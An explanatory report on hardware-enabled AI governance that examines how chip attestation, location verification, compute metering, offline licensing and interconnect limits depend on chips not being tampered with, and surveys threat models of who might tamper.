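# Hardware-enabled AI governance and the assumption that chips have not been tampered with

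## What governments want AI chips to prove, and the parts that prove it

Hardware-enabled AI governance is a set of proposals for applying rules to artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. Such a chip would carry a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in the chip or attached to it that reports on the chip's location or use, or restricts its use. Export authorities could use the reports to catch smugglers, and rival states could use them to check each other's promises about AI development. All the proposals depend on nobody having tampered with the chip, which usually sits in a building that belongs to the party under suspicion. Tampering here means any unauthorised change to a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it), its secret keys or its surroundings that makes its reports false or its restrictions ineffective.

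In this report, the prover is the party whose chips are being examined, and the verifier is the party that wants the truth about them. Export control is the clearest example of the verifier's difficulty. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Yet according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials could reliably learn who held a chip once it had left the country. They check buyers against a blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a new shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list.

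A verifier might want to know more than a chip's location. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government had little besides the developer's own word for the number. Congressman Bill Foster of Illinois plans a bill that would require every advanced chip to verify a valid operating licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). The stakes are higher between states, which also trust each other less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that major powers will not restrain their own AI work without credible assurance that their rivals are doing the same. Opening their laboratories to each other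 could give away secrets and speed up the race, and there is no third party that all of them would trust to inspect for them.

American legislators have so far asked for something looser than proof. As introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. An amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) would require exported chips to have a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether they have been illegally diverted. According to Infobae, site inspections, sworn company declarations and signals from the chip would all satisfy the bill, though a sworn declaration gives a distrustful verifier nothing to check. The bill is not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* in December 2026 that the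 last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

### Why the chip, and why software is not enough

Training a large AI model takes data, algorithms and computing hardware. Data and algorithms can be copied and sent anywhere, but a chip is in one place at a time, and while one party uses it another cannot. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for governing AI through chips on this difference and on how concentrated the industry is. TSMC fabricates the leading chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and ASML and a few other firms supply the manufacturing equipment. These companies are mostly in the United States and allied countries. Frontier developers often use more than 100,000 high-end data-centre AI chips at once. Even so, these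 chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing alone.

Part of this argument will weaken over time. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own chip-design projects, so a mechanism that fits only Nvidia's products would cover less of the market each year. Counting chips works only while the verifier knows which chips to count. O'Gara and colleagues also point to two developments that could make this harder. Reports from November 2023 described assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data-centre use, and some training methods spread one job over several distant clusters.

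Data-centre operators already have software that reports in detail on their machines, and O'Gara and colleagues concede that this may well be the easiest solution when the operator is friendly. AI chips also contain performance counters, which tally arithmetic operations and memory traffic so that programmers can tune their code, but the user can reset them. More generally, the operator has full control of the computer on which any reporting software runs, and can change a figure before sending it. A verifier who distrusts the operator therefore needs a statement that the operator cannot forge. Cryptography can supply one, provided that the chip contains a secret that the operator cannot read.

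### One attestation, step by step

In attestation, a chip uses this secret to produce a signed report on its identity, firmware or configuration, and a remote verifier checks the report. Suppose an export authority wants to know whether a particular Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that reached the market in late 2022, is running approved firmware.

The procedure starts in the factory, where each H100 gets its own device key, a secret number that Edgeless Systems, a vendor of confidential-computing software, describes as "burned into the fuses" at production. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anybody may know. The certificate is in effect a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. O'Gara and colleagues prefer that the chip generate its own key pair. If the factory instead generates the pair outside the chip, copies it in and then deletes the original,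 the deletion must also be taken on trust. They also want the public keys in a registry, so that a verifier can match each reply with a record of ownership.

Secure boot begins when the operator switches the chip on. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes how a small component on the chip checks the firmware for Nvidia's signature and lets only signed firmware run. Hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset. The component that makes the first check is called the root of trust. Each later layer of software depends on the layer before it, so the chain has to start with a piece of silicon that nothing else checks. During the boot the chip also computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit.

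Now the authority sends a challenge: a random number *n* that it has never used before. The freshness matters, because an operator could otherwise record one good reply and send it again for years, long after altering the chip. The chip joins the challenge to its firmware hash *h* and signs both with its private key *k*:

*s* = Sign(*k*, *n* ‖ *h*)

The chip returns *h*, the signature *s* and its certificate. The authority confirms that Nvidia issued the certificate and has not revoked it. It then uses the public key to check that *s* is a valid signature on exactly this *n* and this *h*. Finally, it compares *h* with the manufacturer's reference value for approved firmware. The chip passes if every check succeeds.

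The authority has learned only that something holding *k* signed *n* and *h* after the challenge went out. To conclude that this H100 runs approved firmware, it must also believe that no copy of *k* exists outside the chip, that the circuit that computed *h* did so correctly, and that the approved firmware has no flaw that would let a user take control after the boot. Cryptography cannot establish any of this, because it all depends on the design and condition of a device in the prover's possession. A copied key does the most damage, because an ordinary laptop could then produce replies that the authority cannot distinguish from the chip's.

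Even a perfect signature covers only the data that was signed. The firmware hash doesn't show which country the chip is in, which chips are beside it or what work it did last month. A governance mechanism has to measure these things separately and include the results in the signed data, which makes the measuring component another target for tampering. O'Gara and colleagues note that if somebody corrupts the input to a security module, the small dedicated component that stores keys and signs messages, nobody can trust the output, even if the module processes that input correctly. Attestation also provides no information about a chip that the verifier doesn't know exists.

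### Resistance, evidence and response

Because so much depends on the device key and the circuits around it, designers want to protect them physically from whoever holds the chip. Some kinds of protection leave the verifier with much more work than others.

Tamper resistance makes tampering difficult or expensive. A household safe, for example, can keep out many burglars, but one with a good drill and enough time will open it. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-resistant if its protection costs more to defeat than some of the relevant attackers can afford, but not all of them. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker can defeat. Whether a device is tamper-proof therefore depends on which attackers are considered, and adding more attackers can make the label false without any change to the device.

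Tamper evidence leaves a lasting sign that somebody has been inside a device. The button on a jam jar lid, for example, pops up when the seal breaks. It doesn't stop anyone from opening the jar, so it works only if shoppers check the lid before buying. Tamper-evident chips likewise need an inspector who can enter the data centre, find the right chip and recognise a broken seal.

Tamper response detects an intrusion and reacts to it, much as a cash-transport box stains the banknotes with dye when a thief forces the lid. A chip could erase its device key, after which it could no longer sign anything that a verifier would accept, or it could disable itself altogether. No inspector needs to be present. However, many such designs need power at all times, including during shipment, and a false alarm can disable an honest owner's hardware. O'Gara and colleagues note that even a low rate of false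 alarms could become an operational problem in a cluster of thousands of chips.

### Where the proposals came from

The first detailed scheme, set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), relied heavily on people. It aimed to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of specialised chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could avoid detection by stockpiling untracked chips.

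CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) gave the hardware a larger role, in an approach it called "on-chip governance". In its example design, every high-performance data-centre chip has a hardened security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is up to date and, where the rules require an operating licence, that licence is valid. CNAS proposed starting with firmware updates for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident chips would follow, which might suffice wherever inspectors could visit occasionally, and tamper-proof chips would eventually make visits less necessary. CNAS estimated that the technical work would take at least 18 months and up to four years, with adequate physical security as the hardest part.

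RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, published its own work on hardware-enabled governance in the same year. Kulp and colleagues introduced the "fixed set", a group of chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside, so that nobody can easily join many such groups into one large training cluster. A post on the blog struct (2024) called the idea an old solution, remote attestation plus tamper detection, and likened it to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games. The comparison is useful because both kinds of protection have to withstand attempts by the machine's owner to break them.

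The April 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) go furthest. Petrie and colleagues describe a separate "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world, with access to all data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can check them against agreed rules and sign the result. Both processors sit inside a secure physical enclosure with sensors, and any attempt to open it triggers the erasure of the signing key. The enclosure is meant to withstand "even highly-motivated nation states", and the whole design is meant to be open source so that rival governments can examine it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they concede that early ones may have to compromise on security.

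From 2023 to 2025, the proposals came to rely less on inspectors and more on the chip itself. In Shavit's proposal, an inspector goes to the hardware and collects evidence. The flexHEG reports aim at a device that states could trust without such visits, so the enclosure would have to provide the assurance that the visits used to provide.

### The parts already on sale

Much of the technology already exists. According to CNAS, Apple uses such parts to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, Google uses them to check remotely that its data-centre chips are uncompromised, and many video games rely on a security module in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Nvidia's recent AI chips have device keys, secure boot and attestation. The company's documentation, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, shows that several of its networking chips also have attestation.

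Companies use these parts for confidential computing. A bank that rents chips from a cloud company, for example, does not want the company or its other tenants to read its data, so it runs its work in a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes this as an isolated environment that encrypts data in memory and protects it even if an attacker has compromised the operating system. Before sending anything, the bank asks for an attestation. A regulator could use the same isolation to test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing the test to the company.

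The two uses share parts but have different requirements. Nvidia's chips switch off their performance counters in full confidential mode because the counts could reveal what a customer is doing. A verifier who wants to know how much computation a training run used needs this kind of count, from a meter that the operator can't reset or falsify. A failed attestation also has different consequences in each case. The bank withholds its data and faces a short delay. An export authority that gets no response can't reach the chip, wherever it is, and Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would give the authority no power to switch it off. Nertney and Mandakolathur put denial-of-service attacks outside the scope of Nvidia's protection, which is reasonable for a cloud service, but a governance scheme has to treat an owner unplugging the network cable as an ordinary case.

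The two uses differ most on physical attack. RAND's page repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset custody company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Nvidia promises much less for its own chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential mode addresses "basic physical attacks", such as a device inserted to read the traffic between chip and processor, but they list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. The manufacturer's statement deserves more weight than the customer's praise, and it agrees with CNAS, whose report warns that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Nvidia's location feature relies on the same confidential-computing functions, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

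## How each mechanism depends on an unaltered chip

A valid signature shows that something holding a device key signed a message. To conclude that "this chip is in Singapore" or "this training run stayed under the limit", a verifier needs further steps, each of which relies on some part of the chip working as designed. Mechanisms differ considerably in which part they rely on and how much the verifier loses when it fails.

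### Location

Ping-based location verification bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing the chip's signed reply. The server, which engineers call a landmark, sends a challenge and checks the signature as in any attestation, but it also notes how long the exchange took. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, starts from the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds limits the distance *d*, in kilometres, to

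*d* ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t*

If the landmark is in Singapore and a reply arrives after 3 ms, whatever signed it is at most 300 km away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 ms, even with a straight cable and instant signing. No part of China lies within 300 km of Singapore, so this one reply rules out the whole country, though not Malaysia, which is just across a narrow strait.

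Real replies are slower than this minimum because internet traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS cites a packet that travels 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. It also reports an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. The formula converts 356 ms to 35,600 km, which is farther than any two places on Earth are from each other, so such a reply gives no information about location. Delay can therefore stop an honest owner from proving where a chip is, but it can't make a distant chip look close.

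For the same reason, an owner gains little by slowing the replies on purpose. IAPS suggests a hard limit on reply time, beyond which the authority treats the chip's location as unproven. Systems that try to pinpoint a chip using many landmarks are easier to mislead. IAPS cites 2010 work in which Gill and colleagues added delay to shift a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An export authority that only wants to know whether a chip is outside China doesn't need such a system.

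Faster replies could be more serious. IAPS worries about dark fibre, spare cable that an owner could lease to avoid congestion on the public internet, and estimates that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland would rent for roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. A private line would defeat a scheme calibrated on ordinary internet speeds, but not the formula above, because light travels no faster in a private cable. Radio and satellite signals do travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, and a cautious authority can use that figure instead. The 3 ms reply then puts the signer within 450 km of Singapore, and a reply from Beijing needs at least 30 ms. No signal can beat this limit, but using it would make it harder for honest owners to prove where their chips are. After some trials with real ping times, IAPS thought that chips close to a landmark might fail to prove they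 were close in more than half of cases.

The timing measurement is reliable if the landmarks are secure, but it locates the device key rather than the chip. If the owner copies the key to a laptop in Singapore and ships the chip to Beijing, the laptop answers within 3 ms with a valid signature, and the authority records the chip as being in Singapore. Extra landmarks and better clocks would only locate the laptop more precisely. An owner who can't copy the key would need a machine in Singapore to forward each challenge to the chip in Beijing, and the reply would come back too late to place the chip in Singapore. Location verification therefore depends on the chip keeping its key secret, which IAPS states as an assumption and leaves to other research.

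The key must also stay attached to the part of the chip that does the computing. If it sat in a separate module, the owner could leave the module in Singapore and send the rest to Beijing without learning the key. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie, one of the designers of flexHEG, says that Nvidia's documents place its key on the silicon die, where it is very small and difficult to remove. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) acknowledges that a security component added to an existing accelerator (an AI chip together with its memory and circuit board) may be easier to separate from it.

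### Counting operations

A developer might claim that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A meter on each chip counts the operations, a security module signs the count, and the verifier adds up the signed counts from all the chips involved to check the claim. If someone altered the meter or its connection to the security module, the chip would sign the wrong number even if its signing key stayed secure.

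The cheapest meters are the performance counters already on the chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers these counters the weakest design against a hostile operator because they are accessible through firmware. A verifier who relied on them could accept a large training run as a small one.

Signed logs also describe what the work was. Petrie and Aarne describe products from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab meant to give a credible record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys in the processor and the AI chip sign a temporary key and a record of the software present at the start. The temporary key then signs any code or data that the developer loads later. An auditor with the complete log can check that each item matches its signature. This works only if the trusted execution environment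 keeps the operator out and the hardware keys are secret.

Even then, the log covers only the work the developer chose to log. The scheme does not prevent the developer from running other software on the same chips the next day, or on other chips at the same time, so a flawless record of a small training run does not rule out a much larger unlogged one. The verifier can look for unlogged work in other ways, such as with software that recognises AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for one set of these classifiers across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

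### The guarantee processor and its count

The guarantee processor in the flexHEG reports is meant to reduce reliance on information from the AI chip itself. Petrie and Aarne prefer a version they call an interlock, which sits on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the AI chip, so the verifier can treat the chip largely as a black box. The guarantee processor is also much smaller and simpler than the AI chip, so outsiders could more easily compare its open design with scans of randomly chosen samples.

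A guarantee processor could go in several places. It would be hardest to tamper with inside the main chip, but only the chip's manufacturer could put it there. Petrie and Aarne see the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of a large cluster, as more promising for third parties because data-centre operators can already replace it with another company's product.

Counting operations across many chips is hard because a chip's output depends on work done on other chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip keeps a single running total, B reports 3,000, and A adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

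Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each interlock keep a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. At the start, the operator switches all the accelerators off for long enough to clear their memory, and each interlock gives itself a new session number with a count of zero. Whenever a chip sends data, its interlock attaches the whole log. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are new to it and otherwise keeps the higher of the two figures. If *L*ᵢ[*j*] is interlock *i*'s entry for chip *j*, then on receiving data from *k* it sets, for every *j*,

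*L*ᵢ[*j*] ← max(*L*ᵢ[*j*], *L*ₖ[*j*])

The total behind the data is the sum of the log's entries. In the example, B's log arrives with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has 2,000 for itself, so it keeps that figure, adds 1,000 for B and reports 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log would take up about 30 MB for a million chips, which is small beside the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. Logging every operation in detail would produce far more data. At their rough figure of 10 KB per second for each chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would generate a gigabyte of records every second.

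A developer could cheat without touching the hardware by stopping just under the limit, saving the half-trained model, resetting the cluster, and reloading the model as if it were ordinary data with no history. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the interlock to record a fingerprint of all data that enters from outside. An auditor would have to vouch for the data, or it would have to be old enough. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and outside data had to be at least three months old, a developer would need ten consecutive runs, and more than two years, to reach 10²⁷.

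The scheme still assumes that each interlock has a count of the arithmetic its own accelerator has done. An interlock can monitor what crosses the boundary, but the arithmetic happens inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, scanning the instructions, or estimating the count from power use, but the first two still require some of the trust in the AI chip that the interlock was meant to make unnecessary. The guarantee processor could also repeat a sample of the calculations. Checking just one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power, which is a lot for a small, simple processor.

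The count also depends on every other guarantee processor in the cluster. Because the log travels with the data, an altered device could receive data with a log of 10²⁶ operations and pass it on with a log of almost none. Every unaltered chip that got the data only through that device would then sign a total that was far too low. Petrie and Aarne point out a related weakness in how the chips encrypt their traffic. Each sender uses one key for all its recipients to save effort, so an attacker who broke into one recipient could also forge messages from every sender whose key it held. They suggest occasional extra signatures to limit this risk.

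### Licences that expire

In the mechanisms described so far, the chip reports to a verifier, which decides what to do. Offline licensing, which RAND proposed, is meant to make unlicensed work impossible. A regulator issues each chip a licence for a fixed amount of computing. A meter on the chip deducts the chip's work from that amount, and a throttle slows the chip when the allowance runs out. In RAND's design, as Ansari describes it, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock features of chips they own.

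O'Gara and colleagues set out what a licence would have to contain. The regulator writes a short message with the chip's identity number, a licence number and the permitted amount of work, and signs it with a private key. The owner can deliver the message to the chip by any route, so the chip needs no connection to the regulator. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer permanently stored in the chip. It also checks that the identity number is its own, so that each licence works on only one chip, and that the licence number is higher than the last one it accepted, so that nobody can reuse a licence.

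The meter could track energy, time, memory traffic or several kinds of arithmetic. Petrie has argued for counting clock cycles, the steady ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are relatively hard to falsify and a fair proxy for the number of operations in a training run. Using several meters together would make the total harder to falsify.

Licensing needs quite different protection from location verification. The regulator's public key and the chip's identity number are not secret, and an owner could know every value stored in the chip and still be bound by the licence, so long as nobody could change any of them. An owner who could change them could defeat the licence without learning any secrets. With a different public key in its memory, the chip would accept licences from somebody else, and with a frozen meter, one licence would last for ever. If the throttle failed, the licence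 would have no effect even if every other part worked perfectly. The stored values must also survive a loss of power, because the owner can always switch the chip off.

*Secure boot*, which checks a chip's firmware at startup, already contains most of the logic needed to check a licence, so it looks possible to add licensing quickly. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes offline licensing through a firmware update, and estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. But a firmware update can't improve the underlying hardware, so the licence would be only as secure as the existing hardware protection, which Nvidia doesn't claim will stop sophisticated physical attacks.

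Smaller licences limit how long a smuggled chip stays useful, but they have to be renewed more often. If each licence covers a week's work, a smuggled chip with intact protection is useful for at most a week. The regulator, however, has to issue new licences every week for what may be hundreds of thousands of chips, and a delay would idle an honest owner's data centre.

### Limits on the links between chips

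RAND's other proposal, the fixed set, restricts how chips connect. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data at very high speed. An H100 can move about 900 GB per second over NVLink, Nvidia's link between neighbouring chips, and about 128 GB per second over the route to the wider network. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a request for comment by the Commerce Department, would keep traffic outside an authorised group of chips, or pod, below 1 GB per second.

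O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which each chip is authorised in advance to connect only with the others in its pod. A root of trust checks the connections, and the chips test for altered firmware and unknown devices and disable themselves if they find either. In a more flexible version, each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data, and will not connect with more than a set number of chips, which a regulator could later raise or lower.

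Encryption could do some of the enforcement. If a chip encrypts everything it sends, only chips with the right key can use the data, so whoever distributes the keys decides which chips can work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power, and that encrypting the much heavier traffic between the chip and its memory would take 11%. Dedicated circuits might reduce both figures.

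An owner may need to alter only a few devices to defeat the fixed set, whereas with licensing it normally has to defeat the licence on every chip it wants to use. In a common training method, several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model on a share of the data, then average the changes. Only the averages have to travel between the groups. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry these averages from one supposedly isolated cluster to another. Even if all the other chips were unaltered and passed every test, the verifier would see two modest clusters instead of one large one.

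Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and owners must be able to replace them. But any procedure that admits a replacement chip to a pod could also admit an extra one, so the procedure needs protection as well.

The restriction could also become useless without any tampering. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or weights, across several continents over ordinary internet connections. The groups of chips that trained one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody yet knows whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. If they do, a slow link between pods will do little to restrict training, however well the manufacturer protects the chips. It would make sense to settle that question before paying for an expensive enclosure around a fixed set.

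### Silence and sabotage

Disabling a component is easier to detect with location verification than with offline licensing. If an owner breaks the circuit that signs location replies, the replies stop, and the authority knows which chip to ask about. Missing replies don't prove smuggling, since cables fail, chips wear out, and some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, but they do give the authority a reason to inquire. If the owner instead breaks the throttle in a licensed chip, the chip keeps working at full speed. Offline licensing doesn't require the chip to send anything, so there is no missing message to notice. The owner might stop requesting new licences, but so would an owner whose chip had worn out, and a careful cheat would keep requesting them.

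An owner can defeat a restriction by disabling it, but has to forge reports to deceive a verifier who relies on them, which is usually much harder than stopping them. Reporting has this advantage only if the authority knows which chips should reply and has the staff to follow up when they don't.

The two kinds of mechanism also need different physical protection. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is sufficient for verifying past use, as long as an owner couldn't tamper with many devices unnoticed. They think promises about future use require tamper response, which must permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules. They reason that tamper evidence deters only someone who minds being caught. A government that had decided to abandon a treaty openly could break the seals and train its model, even though inspectors would later find the evidence.

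Combining the two approaches helps somewhat. CNAS wanted operating licences partly to deal with chip owners who refuse a legally required check. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest that a regulator could renew a licence only after auditors receive evidence of proper use. An owner who stopped reporting would then run out of licensed computing. If the owner had also broken the throttle, the chip would keep running, but the auditors would at least notice that the evidence was missing.

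### Why better cryptography is not enough

For most of the claims above, a cleverer protocol could not remove the dependence on an unaltered chip. A distant verifier has only the messages it receives and their arrival times. If an altered device can send the same messages at the same times as an unaltered one, any calculation the verifier performs will give the same result for both. The verifier therefore needs some further reason to believe that only an unaltered chip could have sent those messages. That reason has to come from physical protection that makes alteration hard or from an in-person inspection.

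Cryptography does reduce what a verifier has to guard, from the whole chain of computers and people that handle a report to a short key and the few circuits that produce the data to be signed. The key and those circuits still have to be in the owner's building.

Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial exception. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular computation gave a particular result, without revealing any of the private data used. A developer could publish a fingerprint of a model and then prove that the model with that fingerprint scored 80% on an agreed safety test, while keeping the model itself secret. For a claim like this, the verifier wouldn't need to trust the developer's chips, because tampering with them couldn't produce a valid proof of a false score.

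The first obstacle is the amount of computation required. In an essay on hardware verification, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive in the context of AI", despite steady progress driven by blockchains, which have far less data to verify. IFP gives no figure, but if proving a computation took only ten times as much work as doing it, a training run that occupied a cluster for three months would need two and a half years of proving on the same machines. At a thousand times the work, it would need 250 years. Shavit also judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for checking training runs, and proposed instead that the prover and the verifier do the checking on a neutral cluster that both trust. They would then have to trust that cluster's chips instead of the prover's.

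Even if generating proofs took no extra computation, they would leave most of the governance problem unsolved. A proof that one training run used 10²⁵ operations doesn't show that the developer had no second run. It also can't show which country a chip is in or how many other chips are connected to it. Export controls and limits on training depend largely on facts like these, and a verifier can learn them only from measurements of real machines.

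### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without new fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and chose the lower rating where sources disagreed. The ratings therefore measure how far a proposal has developed and are not test results.

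Several mechanisms get two ratings, usually because a version that must withstand a hostile owner needs more development than one that doesn't. Location verification is near-term as software, but a version with strongly tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D. Remote attestation is near-term for existing commercial uses but requires R&D for use against a state with physical access to the chip. Compute licensing is deployable now if developers only report to a regulator, but requires R&D if the chip has to enforce the licence. Remote disablement also requires R&D, and Ansari thinks it is politically speculative because so many governments would object to a foreign off-switch.

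Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a manufacturer began work on integrated guarantee hardware, the new chips would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. They want a system ready by 2027, so they are particularly interested in parts that can be added to existing machines, even though these would be less securely attached.

| Mechanism | Parts the verifier must trust | What the verifier wrongly believes if one fails | Ansari's rating |
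|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location verification | Secrecy of the device key, its attachment to the chip, the landmark servers | The chip is near the landmark, when only its key is there | Near-term as software; requires R&D with strong tamper resistance |
| Counts from on-chip meters | The meters, the firmware that reads them, the device key | A large training run was a small one | Requires R&D |
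| Signed workload logs | The trusted execution environment and its keys | The log is an accurate record of the work | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | The interlock, the local count, every other guarantee processor, the enclosure | A model's total includes all the work behind it | Requires R&D |
| Offline licensing | The stored public key, the licence number, the meter, the throttle | A chip without a licence is slow or idle, when it is running at full speed | Requires R&D |
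| Fixed set | The list of permitted chips, the limit on outside traffic, nearly every device in the pod | Two clusters are separate, when they are training one model | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits outside it |

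## Threat models: who might tamper, and with what resources

How far a verifier can trust a meter, a device key or a throttle depends on who wants to defeat it. A lock that would stop a small reseller might delay a defence ministry only briefly. Security engineers write down their assumptions about attackers in a threat model. For a governed chip, the model has to cover who might tamper, what access they have, how much they can spend, and how much they would mind being caught.

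### Three rankings of attackers

CNAS calls anyone who tries to get around a mechanism an adversary, including a company dodging a regulation as well as a hostile state. It ranks contexts by how adversarial they are, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt its definitions. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very heavily and don't care who finds out. A state that signs a treaty and cheats in secret is covertly adversarial. It becomes openly adversarial when it renounces the treaty, even if its chips and their location stay the same.

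In this ranking, attackers who spend more also care less about detection, so it has no place for a poor attacker who doesn't care about detection. A smuggler whose shell company cost a few thousand dollars can abandon it when investigators arrive, so evidence of tampering would hardly deter him. But he couldn't pay for a laboratory, so fairly modest tamper resistance might stop him.

CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to study the likely attackers in each export market before deciding which security features to require there. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly proposes giving companies that build in such features easier access to allied and neutral markets, but not to China or Russia, because users there might circumvent the features.

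Ansari ranks attackers by who they are and what they can do. Commercial actors mostly look for flaws in software, such as weak firmware checks or mistakes in licence validation. Well-resourced non-state groups can also attack some chips physically, using commercially available equipment. States have specialised laboratories whose staff can open a chip and read or edit its circuits. Ansari concludes that protection can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leaves evidence that inspectors could later find if a state cheats.

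These labels are only a rough guide to ability. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the few companies at the frontier of AI each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on developing it, so some commercial actors could outspend most non-state groups. The equipment for tampering is also available outside governments. Chip manufacturers use electron microscopes and ion-beam tools to inspect and modify chips when looking for faults, and O'Gara and colleagues report that these tools are getting cheaper.

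RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) quantifies attackers' capabilities, but for stealing trained models rather than tampering with chips. It ranks operations on five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels for the theft of research ideas.

| Level | People and time | Maximum budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
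|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
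| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. For comparison, American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations of all sizes in 2011. The budgets can overstate the cost of an attack for a state, which already has tools and staff from earlier operations and so spends far less than an attacker starting from nothing.

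RAND's levels are least certain for the threats that matter most to chip governance. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but less about OC4 and OC5, and their opinions on physical and supply-chain attacks varied widely. Many of them also said most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

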